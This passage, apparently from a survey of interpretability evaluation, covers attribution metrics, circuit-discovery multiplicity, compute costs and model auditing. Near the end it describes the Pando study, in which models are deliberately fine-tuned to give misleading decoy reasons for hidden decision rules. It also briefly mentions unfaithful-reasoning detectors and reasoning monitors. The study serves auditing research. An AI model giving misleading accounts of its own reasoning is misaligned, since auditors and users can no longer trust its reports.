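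MIB includes one of these models and scores methods on it by AUROC, which here is the probability that an edge in the true circuit ranks above one outside it. Ranking methods by AUROC gives a different order from ranking them by CMD. On the known circuit, edge attribution patching with average activations had an AUROC of 0.78, while the version with integrated gradients on the inputs had 0.71. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, the integrated gradients version had the better CMD, 0.03 compared with 0.29. The models and tasks differ, so these results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason to doubt that the most faithful circuit is also the most accurate.

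Comparisons of this kind have to control for circuit size, since a larger circuit is more likely to include the true edges. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) runs four discovery methods on the same 100 prompts and, for ACDC, extracts a circuit of the same size as the reference. Written explanations can also be checked against known algorithms. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test whether language-model agents can explain what a circuit's components do, which benchmarks for locating circuits don't measure.

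### Networks that have learned nothing

Another control is to apply an explanation method to a network with random weights. If the results look the same as for a trained network, they can't depend on anything the network learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tried this on saliency maps for image classifiers, replacing the learned weights with random ones layer by layer from the output backward. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when the upper layers were random. The method was acting largely as an edge detector, so its maps still outlined the object in the picture, which was also why people had found them convincing.

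In 2025, Heap and colleagues ran a similar test on SAEs, training them on Pythia models with trained and random weights and scoring the features' automatic labels. The label scores were often similar for trained and random models, as were some measures of reconstruction. This is probably because text already contains many sparse patterns, such as individual words, and a random network preserves many of them. An SAE trained on a random network can therefore learn a feature that responds reliably to the word "dog" and gets a good label score.

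This result means that a high label score is not evidence that a feature reflects learned computation. It does not show that SAE features from trained models are meaningless. The features from random networks were mostly simple ones tied to particular tokens, while trained networks also had more abstract ones. Passing the random-network control shows only that an explanation depends on the weights, and an inaccurate explanation can depend on them too.

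### What each score rewards and misses

| Score | Rewards | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Words whose removal lowers confidence | Words with duplicates elsewhere; effects of unnatural text |
| Sufficiency | Words that preserve the prediction alone | Words that matter only in combination with others |
| Deletion curve | Ranking the most damaging words first | Redundant words; effects of unnatural text |
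| Normalised faithfulness | Circuits that perform the task alone | Whether the model needs the circuit; errors hidden by averaging |
| CPR | Strong task performance across circuit sizes | Overshoot; the quality of very small circuits |
| CMD | Matching the model's average performance across sizes | Mismatches on single prompts; the quality of very small circuits |
| Kill | Circuits whose removal damages the task | Damage to other tasks, which net subtracts |
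| Interchange intervention accuracy | Variables that change the output as an algorithm predicts | Variables that a flexible map created |
| Replacement and completeness scores | Attribution graphs with little influence from error nodes | Whether the original model uses the same features |
| Simulatability | Explanations that help predict new outputs | False causes that accompany the real one in the test inputs |
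| Feature-label score | Labels that predict where a feature is active | The feature's effect on the output; whether the network learned it |
| Recovery of a known circuit | Finding the components that do the work | Whether the method also works on large, ordinary models |

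## Do two analysts reach the same explanation?

A good score for one explanation does not rule out another that scores equally well. If two competent analysts explain the same model's output differently, a reader may be unable to tell which explanation to believe, or whether the two conflict.

### When attribution methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-one had often seen different methods explain the same prediction differently. One described a loan denial in which a bankruptcy favoured denial according to one explanation and approval according to another.

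The researchers then compared six attribution methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. Their only language task used a small recurrent network that sorted news sentences by topic. For each sentence, they took the 11 words that each method scored highest and calculated

feature agreement = share of the 11 words that are in both lists

rank agreement = share of the 11 words that are in the same position in both lists

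Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but this overstates the disagreement. Adding one word to the top of a list moves every other word down a place, so two lists can share 10 of their 11 words and still have a rank agreement of zero. Feature agreement was higher, reaching 0.61 for plain gradients and gradient times input. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, people either resolved such conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

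Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same baseline and the same rule for what the model outputs when parts of the input are missing. Deletion and Shapley values, for example, score AND differently because they measure different things. The paper recommends first checking that the methods explain the same output number and score the same units. Even results from a single method can fail this check, as they did when Nguyen scored a token by its probability instead of its log-probability.

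Other disagreements come from biases in the methods themselves. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compares six methods on two classifiers related to BERT, a 2018 language model. It looks for lexical bias, where a method systematically favours certain words, and position bias, where it favours certain places in the text. It argues that these biases can depend on the method, the type of model and even the random seed.

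Training-data attribution has a similar problem. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares 12 methods and finds that those that define similarity the same way, such as by shared words or similar gradients, mostly agree, but those that define it differently can't reliably replace one another. Agreement may therefore reflect shared assumptions more than accuracy. This fits Xie and Al-Moubayed's finding that attribution methods agreed better with one another than with measured effects.

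### Asking the model in different words

An analyst who asks a model to explain itself has to choose a prompt. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests models that edit a text to show what would have changed their answer. A prompt that included the chat history gave the most faithful edits in 12 of 20 settings. Telling the model to identify the important words first made its edits smaller and more like human edits, but less faithful.

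A model's explanation can also depend on the form requested. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), models decided whether two records described the same thing, then scored the importance of each attribute and gave an edit that would reverse the decision. The edits by ChatGPT-5 and especially Llama-3.1 often changed attributes that the same model had scored as less important, while Claude-4.6 was more consistent. Such a mismatch is not necessarily a contradiction, because changing an important attribute may not be enough to reverse a decision.

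*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) examines models' reports of their own internal state while they work on a task. The reports of all four frontier models tested shifted when a tool irrelevant to the task was described as a source of relief. An instruction to ignore the description did not suppress the effect in two of them. The models were reporting a state rather than explaining an answer, so this is only indirect evidence about explanations of answers.

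### Many circuits in one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether circuit analysis has a unique answer in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this, including

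(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

These formulas always give the same output but use different intermediate steps.

When the researchers ran each possible circuit in this network on its own, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit. One neuron can have several readings because its activation can take many values, while a gate outputs only 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. An analyst who counts anything above 0.5 as "on" will say the neuron computes OR, and one who sets the cutoff at 1.5 will say it computes AND.

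Starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network did not give a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for both, with 159 ways of mapping them onto the network. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five in further experiments, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading.

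The counts probably exaggerate the variety, since some circuits may differ only in connections that hardly matter. But the matches for two different algorithms do conflict, and choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Finding out which algorithm a network uses requires a unique explanation, though Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control the network may not need one.

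### One circuit, many scores

Exhaustive searches are impossible in language models, so analysts usually rely on faithfulness scores to judge a circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, varying how they ablated the rest of the model. The original test gave 87%, but other reasonable choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The test that best matches the circuit's description ablates individual edges at the specified token positions, and its median score was well above 100%.

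The result also depends on whether analysts average across prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 on both. Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50% + 200%)/2, or 125%. Some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

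Miller and colleagues also explain why ACDC had seemed to fail when it used corrupted activations on two tiny transformers with known algorithms. In one of them, a connection matters only because it carries each token's position. The position is the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so swapping in the corrupted activation changes nothing and the connection looks unnecessary. Replacing the activation with zero destroys the position information, which makes the connection look essential. The accepted circuits included the connections needed under this zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead compared against the circuits needed under corrupted activations, ACDC and two other methods recovered them perfectly.

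Analysts who use different ablations may therefore be studying different tasks. In the Mary and John sentence, an analyst who uses zero ablation is looking for everything the model needs to produce "Mary", including the mechanism that makes it predict a name next. Replacing activations with averages over similar sentences preserves that mechanism, so an analyst who does this is studying only how the model selects between the names.

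### Explanation multiplicity

In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Mahale measured how much an explanation changes when many of these choices vary together, again using GPT-2 small and the indirect object task. Mahale varied the search method, ablation, corrupted prompts, metric, size threshold, prompt wording and random sample of prompts. Each option came from published work. One of the seven search methods crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the size threshold, so 7,561 produced a result.

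A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. It said whether the circuit lay mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed, giving nine possible statements. The flip rate is the share of pairs of combinations that give different statements:

flip rate = 1 − Σ over statements of n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

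where n is the number of combinations that give a particular statement and N is the total. For example, suppose four of six analysts say "early layers" and two say "late layers". They form 15 pairs. In six pairs both say "early", in one both say "late", and in the other eight they disagree, so the flip rate is 8/15, or 53%. The formula gives the same result: 1 − (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5) = 0.53.

Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, that the circuit is distributed and mainly in early layers, came from 41.1% of the combinations. Another 28.5% led to the statement that it is sparse and mainly in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined edges.

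Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit has an overlap of only 0.1% with it, and the two can lie mainly in different layers without contradicting each other. When Mahale dropped size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. Random circuits had a flip rate of 38.2%, so the search methods found something more stable than chance.

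That 27.1% averages over two very different groups. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges led to the same statement, but so did random circuits of that size, because they include nearly a third of the model's edges and touch every component. The statements from the 2,492 circuits with 10 edges differed in 45% of pairs, but these circuits got only about 51% of prompts right. If getting a prompt right means preferring the correct name to the other, as seems likely, they did little better than chance, and a careful analyst would have rejected them. The fairest test of the method is probably the circuits of 20 to 2,000 edges, which had flip rates from 34% to 58%, depending on size.

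Two analysts who agreed on only one setting could still reach different explanations. Using the same metric reduced the flip rate most, but it was still 59.4% when circuits could differ in size. Using the same random sample made almost no difference.

The study has one author and covers one model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it. Mahale also chose the program that turned circuits into statements. Other ways of dividing the sizes gave flip rates of 70% to 77%, so the exact boundaries matter little. But a program that described what the heads do could give quite different results. For example, two circuits containing different name movers might both yield the statement "copies the name that appears once".

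### Different circuits or different mechanisms?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation. The study used five Pythia models and a copying task, in which a sequence of unrelated words starts to repeat and the model must supply the next word. The researchers ran ACDC separately on rarer and more common words, producing 75 circuits. Pairs of circuits shared an average of 37% to 79% of their combined edges, depending on the model.

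The differences seemed to have little to do with word frequency. Edges found for only one frequency range kept 81% to 97% of their benefit on the others. In all but the smallest model, edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests can detect separate mechanisms, since they did so in small transformers that the researchers trained to follow two different rules.

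This is good evidence that circuits with different edges do not necessarily use different mechanisms. But the researchers kept the search method and its settings fixed and varied only the words, so their circuits had much more in common from the start than Mahale's did.

Mahale tested the reply that the circuits are interchangeable versions of one mechanism by checking whether pairs of them got the same prompts right. The pairs agreed on 60% of prompts, about as often as unrelated circuits of the same accuracy would. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the reply is wrong. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because kappa for accurate circuits depends on whether they make the same few errors. Two circuits could share a mechanism but fail on different prompts because of the other edges they include.

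Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits with little in common by penalising edges that an earlier circuit had used. In GPT-2 small, they found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that each ranked the right name above the wrong one in every indirect object sentence, even with all other edges set to zero. The two shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both, while random circuits of those sizes would share about 46. Even without the penalty, changing only the order in which ACDC tested the attention heads gave circuits that averaged 353 edges but had only 174 in common.

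Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has many valid mechanisms, all active in normal use. Their results also suggest that the small overlap between circuits matters. Twenty of their circuits had only 11 edges in common, but a shared core of that size did the task with over 90% accuracy. Removing the smaller of the two circuits above lowered the model's accuracy to 46%, although the other should still have done the task if the two were independent. Accuracy may have dropped because the removal also took out the 96 edges they share.

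They even found a circuit of three edges that was right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of head 10.7, and then to the output. This is surprising because Wang and colleagues classed head 10.7 as a negative name mover, which works against the right answer. A likely explanation is that when its query and key inputs are zero, the head spreads its attention fairly evenly and lowers the score of each word it attends to. "John" appears twice, so its score falls more than that of "Mary". If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a method that the full model probably doesn't use, and its accuracy is not evidence of a second mechanism in normal operation.

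Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternative explanations within small groups of neurons. For example, the answer to "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" is "Scar". When Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with those from a question about the main character, the models answered "Simba" instead. Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and a range of similar questions, this kind of patch reversed the model's preference in 28 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the preference.

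These subsets may be parts of one mechanism, because the neurons' effects were roughly additive. If each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead of "Scar" over "Simba" by 0.5, any five can reverse a lead of 2, so the group contains two separate sets that can each do so. Reversing a lead of 4 takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. Consistent with this, Yavuz found that separate sets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation.

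### Explanations that someone has to file

Disagreement between analysts matters most when people must rely on an explanation but cannot repeat the analysis. Annex IV of the EU's AI Act lists the technical documentation that providers of high-risk AI systems must file. According to Mahale, who quotes the text as amended in July 2026, it includes "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help interpret the outputs. Article 86 gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

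The July amendments also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The postponed duties include the filing duty under Annex IV. It is less clear how far the delay affects Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act.

None of the quoted provisions mentions circuits, but a provider might use a circuit as evidence of a system's general logic. Mahale proposes accepting such evidence only if enough defensible analyses give the same statement. With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% must agree. In the GPT-2 small study, 41.1% of analyses gave the most common statement. Even for the simplest version written for an affected person, which had only two possible statements, the share was 72.9%.

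A rule of this kind would make it harder for a provider to try different settings until one produced a convenient account. But the account might still be wrong, even if a regulator brought agreement between analysts to 100% by prescribing every setting.

Attribution poses the same problem for an individual decision. In the loan case that Krishna and colleagues heard about, the applicant could have received either account of the bankruptcy, depending on which method the lender used. Rerunning the system with the bankruptcy removed from the application would give a more reliable answer, but only to the narrower question of whether the decision would have changed. Two analysts who make the same edit to the same system should get the same result unless its outputs vary randomly, but they would still have to agree on which edits to try.

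## What does each approach cost, and how far does it scale?

An explanation that takes a day of work may be worthwhile for one important output, but nobody can produce one for every output. Mahale repeated circuit analysis under thousands of settings, which would be impossible if each repetition took a day of work. The work includes running the model, training any extra networks the method needs, and reading the results. For the most detailed explanations, reading can be the hardest part to scale.

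### Model runs per explanation

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, which only runs the model. The Mary and John sentence has 14 tokens, and scoring all of them against one output takes the following number of passes:

| Method | Passes for n tokens | Passes for 14 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward |
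| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 50 forward, 50 backward |
| Deletion | n + 1 forward | 15 forward |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ forward | 16,384 forward |

For a text of 100 tokens, deleting one token at a time takes 101 passes through the model, and computing exact Shapley values takes about 10³⁰. The number of passes for LIME depends on how many variants of the text the analyst chooses to run. Distilling a decision tree takes one pass for each training example, but reading an explanation off the finished tree takes almost no computation.

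A self-explanation takes one or a few extra queries, or none if the model has already written out its reasoning. Checking the explanation takes more queries. To establish one cause of one error, for example, Karvonen and colleagues compared 30 responses from before they renamed a function's parameters with 30 from after.

### Testing 32,491 edges

For circuits, the number of passes depends on how many connections the analyst wants to test. Mahale counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Number the layers b = 0 to 11. A head in layer b can read from the token vector and from the 12 heads and one MLP in each earlier layer, which makes 1 + 13b sources. The layer's 12 heads each have separate query, key and value inputs, or 36 inputs in all. The MLP reads from the same sources and from the 12 heads in its own layer, and the final output reads from all 157 sources:

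heads: Σ 36 × (1 + 13b) = 31,320

MLPs: Σ (13 + 13b) = 1,014

output: 157

total: 31,320 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491

Patching every edge separately takes 32,491 forward passes for one pair of prompts, and over 3 million for 100 pairs. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, which is about 8,000 times less computation. The version with integrated gradients needs more passes as the number of steps grows, but still takes far less computation than patching every edge separately.

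The gap widens with model size. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the same way of counting gives about 1.6 million edges. Attribution patching still takes three passes per prompt pair, although each pass is slower.

Learned features create many more possible connections, about 268 million between two layers of 16,384 features each. CircuitLasso, the method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses neither patching nor backward passes. It runs the model once on each prompt, records the activations, and fits a linear regression that predicts each component's activation from those of earlier components. A penalty sets most of the regression coefficients to zero, and the rest become the circuit's edges.

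CircuitLasso took an average of 16.3 seconds per circuit on 17 small transformers with known circuits, compared with 33.7 seconds for edge attribution patching and 49.1 seconds for the version with integrated gradients. CircuitLasso's circuits had an average of 3.16 missing or extra edges, compared with 3.61 for edge attribution patching and 2.98 for the integrated-gradients version.

Yin and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which Marks and colleagues removed gender features from a classifier of professions. With Gemma 2 9B, CircuitLasso selected features in 107 seconds, compared with 908 for the original method, and the edited classifier was slightly more accurate. But CircuitLasso ranked the features of only one layer here, so part of the speedup may come from a smaller search. Neither time includes reading the features and deciding which ones concern gender.

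The more serious limitation is that the regression finds correlations. In GPT-2 small, it connected a feature for hunger and thirst to a later feature for words such as "himself". Yin and colleagues call this connection spurious and suggest that the two kinds of word often occurred in the same sentences. CircuitLasso takes little compute partly because it omits the intervention that could have exposed the mistake. It may be most useful for shortlisting edges to patch.

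### Training a dictionary

Tracing computations through features first requires a trained dictionary of features, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Gemma Scope, a 2024 collection of over 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, took more than a fifth as much compute as training GPT-3. Its developers also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. They released the SAEs for free, so other researchers can use them without repeating this work.

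Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) need more parameters for each feature, because a feature has a separate output vector for its own layer and every later one. In a model with 26 layers, that makes 26 × 27 / 2 = 351 sets of output vectors, compared with 26 for separate transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate the training costs for two Gemma 2 models, assuming that the hardware runs at 50% of its peak speed:

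| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |

Training the CLTs takes little compute compared with training the models themselves. Google trained the 2B model on about 2 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10²² operations, so its CLT would add about 1%. The larger CLT needs 18 times as much compute as the smaller one. The estimates don't cover Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose largest CLT trained on about 16 billion tokens.

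Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), despite their extra parameters, did as well as or better than separate transcoders for the same training compute, depending on the measure, because they needed fewer features.

A training run by an academic group suggests that the estimates may be optimistic. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, as reported in *CLT-Forge*. Such a CLT has about 20 billion parameters, many times more than the model it explains. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training needed about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would take only 20 GPU-hours at 50% of peak speed.

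CLT-Forge, the open-source library from Draye and colleagues, splits the features across GPUs so that no single GPU has to hold the whole CLT. Once few features are active on each token, it reads only those features' output vectors. It also stores activations at lower precision and compresses them, which Draye and colleagues say cut storage for this run from about 20 terabytes to about 4, but their stated maximum compression of 3.6 times would leave about 5.6 terabytes. The lower precision introduces an error of 12.5% in the stored activations.

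Even large laboratories limit where they train CLTs. Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 as a full set of tools for the Gemma 3 family, whose models have up to 27 billion parameters. The technical report, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), lists SAEs and ordinary transcoders for every layer of all five models, but CLTs only for the two smallest, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

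The reason is probably that a CLT's parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, as does its compute without optimisation. McDougall and colleagues made the compute grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers by calculating only with active features. They also shortened training by starting each CLT from dictionaries already trained on single layers. Neither step reduces the parameter count.

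### Two hours to read one graph

Once a dictionary exists, building an attribution graph takes fairly little compute. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) calculates all the direct effects on a feature with one backward pass, so a graph takes about one pass for each feature it has to explain. For Gemma 2 2B, the library needs a GPU with about 15 gigabytes of memory, which Google's free Colab service provides. Larger models need up to 40 gigabytes. To fit within these limits, the library keeps most of the transcoders' parameters on disk until it needs them.

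Reading the graph takes much longer. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) report that a graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma 2 2B usually contains 600 to 5,000 features. They cite an earlier estimate that an experienced analyst needs about two hours to interpret one prompt. The analyst spends much of that time working out what the features represent and which belong together.

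Lindsey and colleagues reportedly gained satisfying insight from the graphs for only about 25% of the prompts they tried. If failures took as long as successes, each useful explanation would require eight hours of reading. This is only a rough guide, because analysts probably give up on some graphs sooner, and the researchers chose the prompts and judged success themselves.

Birardi and Paulo automate the grouping of features. For a prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model writes four or five other prompts about the same concepts. The program records where each feature is most active in each prompt, then uses fixed rules to give the feature a name and one of four roles. For example, one feature was most active on "is" in the original prompt and could have been mistaken for a detector of that word. In the other prompts it was most active on various small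 words just before "capital", so the program labelled it as a feature that promotes the word "capital".

On the Dallas graph, the program put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. An existing human annotation of the same graph used 21 features in five groups. The automatic groups carried 53% of the influence from input to output, compared with 30% for the human ones, but 21 features are much easier for a person to check.

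The researchers tested the groups by trying to make the model answer "Austin" when the prompt described a city in another state. They suppressed the features for the original state and amplified those for Texas. This worked for 40 of the 49 other states when they used the automatic groups for Texas, and for 38 when they used the human ones. Random features never worked, and the most influential features in the graph, chosen without regard to meaning, worked for six states.

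Across all pairs of states, the automatic groups changed the answer as intended in 72.8% of cases. The rate was 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names. These rates are somewhat generous, because the researchers tried up to seven combinations of groups for each pair, searched for a strength that worked, and counted any success. A similar search with the random features succeeded in at most 7.6% of cases, so the groups do capture something real. But all four subjects involve recalling a fact in two steps, and grouping features may be much harder for a less orderly task, such as deciding whether to refuse a request.

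### Limits that faster computers do not remove

Anthropic could trace Claude 3.5 Haiku because it owns the model. An outside user of a commercial model usually lacks white-box access and has to rely on surrogates, self-explanations and, if the provider reveals token probabilities, deletion scores.

Most circuit methods also explain only one output token at a time. By default, circuit-tracer explains up to ten of the most likely next tokens, stopping once they cover 95% of the probability, but all are candidates for the same position. Explaining a 500-token answer would require 500 graphs, which would take 1,000 hours to read at two hours each. Hanna and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how to combine circuits for individual inputs into one account of a task. Shen and colleagues' detector of unfaithful reasoning avoids some of this work by tracing only a few tokens per sentence, but it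 does not produce an account a person can read.

Input attribution handles long answers more easily because the analyst can score the log-probability of the whole answer at once, but the result doesn't show which part of the answer each input token affected. A self-explanation can cover the whole answer in a single query.

Long texts also make attribution graphs much larger. With about 100 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has 2,000 features and about 2 million possible edges. A 10,000-token reasoning trace would have a million features and about 500 billion possible edges. Storing one four-byte number for each edge would take 2 terabytes. Analysts can limit the number of features in the graph, but the graph may then leave out something important.

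Researchers have applied simpler circuit methods to fairly large models. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues used activation patching on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and found a small set of components that select the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Their attempts to work out what the heads among these components represent had mixed results. Yin and colleagues note that searches over individual edges have been run on models as large as CodeLlama-13B.

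Attribution graphs have mostly covered smaller models. circuit-tracer works on models with up to 14 billion parameters, using a separate transcoder for each layer. The best-documented graphs of a commercial model are those of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024 whose size Anthropic has not disclosed. By comparison, Achtibat and colleagues tested relevance propagation on Mixtral 8x7B, which has about 47 billion parameters. OpenAI has tested monitors of written reasoning on its flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

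### Paying during training instead

Developers can also put in the effort earlier, by training a model whose parts are easier to understand. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers reported on weight-sparse transformers, in which training forces most weights to zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the circuits are small enough to read. Making the weights sparser also made the models less capable. Larger models offered a better balance between capability and interpretability, but the researchers had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

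In Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues insert a module between the model's last layer and its output. The module expresses the activations as a sum of named concepts and a remainder, so each concept's contribution to a logit is exact, and nobody has to train a separate dictionary. But the developers had to label the training data, so they compiled over 33,000 concepts and trained another model to mark them in more than a trillion tokens of text.

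Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. This comparison does not isolate how much interpretability reduces performance, because less training would also lower the scores. Madsen and colleagues tested this more directly by training smaller models with and without the concept module, using the same compute. The models with the module performed slightly worse, and the gap did not grow as compute increased a thousandfold.

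These are the developers' own results, and the largest model tested has only 8 billion parameters. The module takes up 4% of those parameters, and the prediction that this share would fall below 1% in the largest models is untested. The exact scores cover only the last step, from concepts to output. Tracing how the earlier layers produce those concepts is as hard as in any other transformer. Neither approach helps someone who needs to explain an existing model.

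### Costs compared

| Approach | Access needed | Compute | Human work | Scale demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion scores | Outputs with probabilities | n + 1 runs for n tokens | Choosing replacements and reading scores | Any model that returns probabilities |
| Gradient or relevance scores | Weights | One forward and one backward pass, or one such pair per step for integrated gradients | Choosing a baseline or rules and reading scores | Mixtral 8x7B, about 47 billion parameters |
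| Surrogate model | Outputs | One run per training example | Choosing the surrogate's inputs | Any model, but only on narrow tasks |
| Self-explanation | Outputs | A few queries, and many more to check it | Reading the text | GPT-6 Astra |
| Circuit of heads and MLPs | Weights | One run per edge, or three passes for estimates of all edges | Designing prompt pairs and working out what each part does | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters |
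| Attribution graph | Weights and trained transcoders | One backward pass per feature, after an estimated 210 to 3,844 GPU-hours to train a CLT for a model of 2 to 9 billion parameters | About two hours per prompt | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size undisclosed); open models up to 14 billion parameters |
| Model with built-in concepts | Control of training | A full training run | Building and checking the concept labels | Steerling-8B |

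## Which explanations help to predict or audit a model?

The easiest way to predict a model's behaviour, or to audit it for behaviour that its developers never intended, is usually to question the model and watch what it does. Spending two hours reading an attribution graph is worthwhile only if the graph reveals something that an easier method would miss. A fair test of an interpretability tool therefore compares an auditor who has the tool with one who has only the model's answers.

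### When asking would have been enough

An interpretability tool can get credit for information that the auditor could have obtained by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder. For example, an auditor might use SAE features to discover that a loan model rejects anyone who has missed a payment. If the model would have given the same reason when asked, the discovery is correct, but the auditor didn't need the features to make it.

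They also derive a limit on how much a tool can add. Let D be the model's answers to some test queries, V its explanation in words, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. For the best possible predictor,

gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already knows D, V and X. If the model's output already contains its whole rule, I is zero and no tool can improve an ideal predictor. Real predictors are not ideal, and a tool may make them more accurate just by presenting known information more conveniently, so a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the tool found anything new.

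### 720 models with planted rules

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each to follow its own hidden rule, to control what an auditor could learn by asking. In one scenario, the input describes a car in ten fields, such as brand, year, condition and price, and the model answers yes or no to buying it. The other two scenarios involve choosing films and flagging policy violations. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the ten fields. A one-field rule might be "yes if the car is used".

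The researchers trained a third of the models on answers alone. Another third also learned to give the true reason after each answer. The rest learned to give a reason from a decoy tree that shared no fields with the real one, so a model that decided by the car's condition might cite its brand. Each combination of scenario, training condition and tree depth had 20 models, for a total of 3 × 3 × 4 × 20 = 720.

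The auditor consisted of two language models. GPT-5.1 received ten random inputs with the fine-tuned model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool on those inputs, and proposed a rule that might explain the answers. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other inputs, and the score was the share of the fine-tuned model's answers it predicted correctly.

The tools covered all three approaches. Plain gradients and RelP served as input attribution, since the researchers used RelP's modified backward pass to score the input fields instead of internal components. The external explanation was the model's own reason, which they obtained by starting its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue. For circuit analysis, they gave GPT-5.1 an attribution graph in text form, filtered and cut to about 200,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

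| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation training | Faithful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP scores | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient scores | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| The model's own reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
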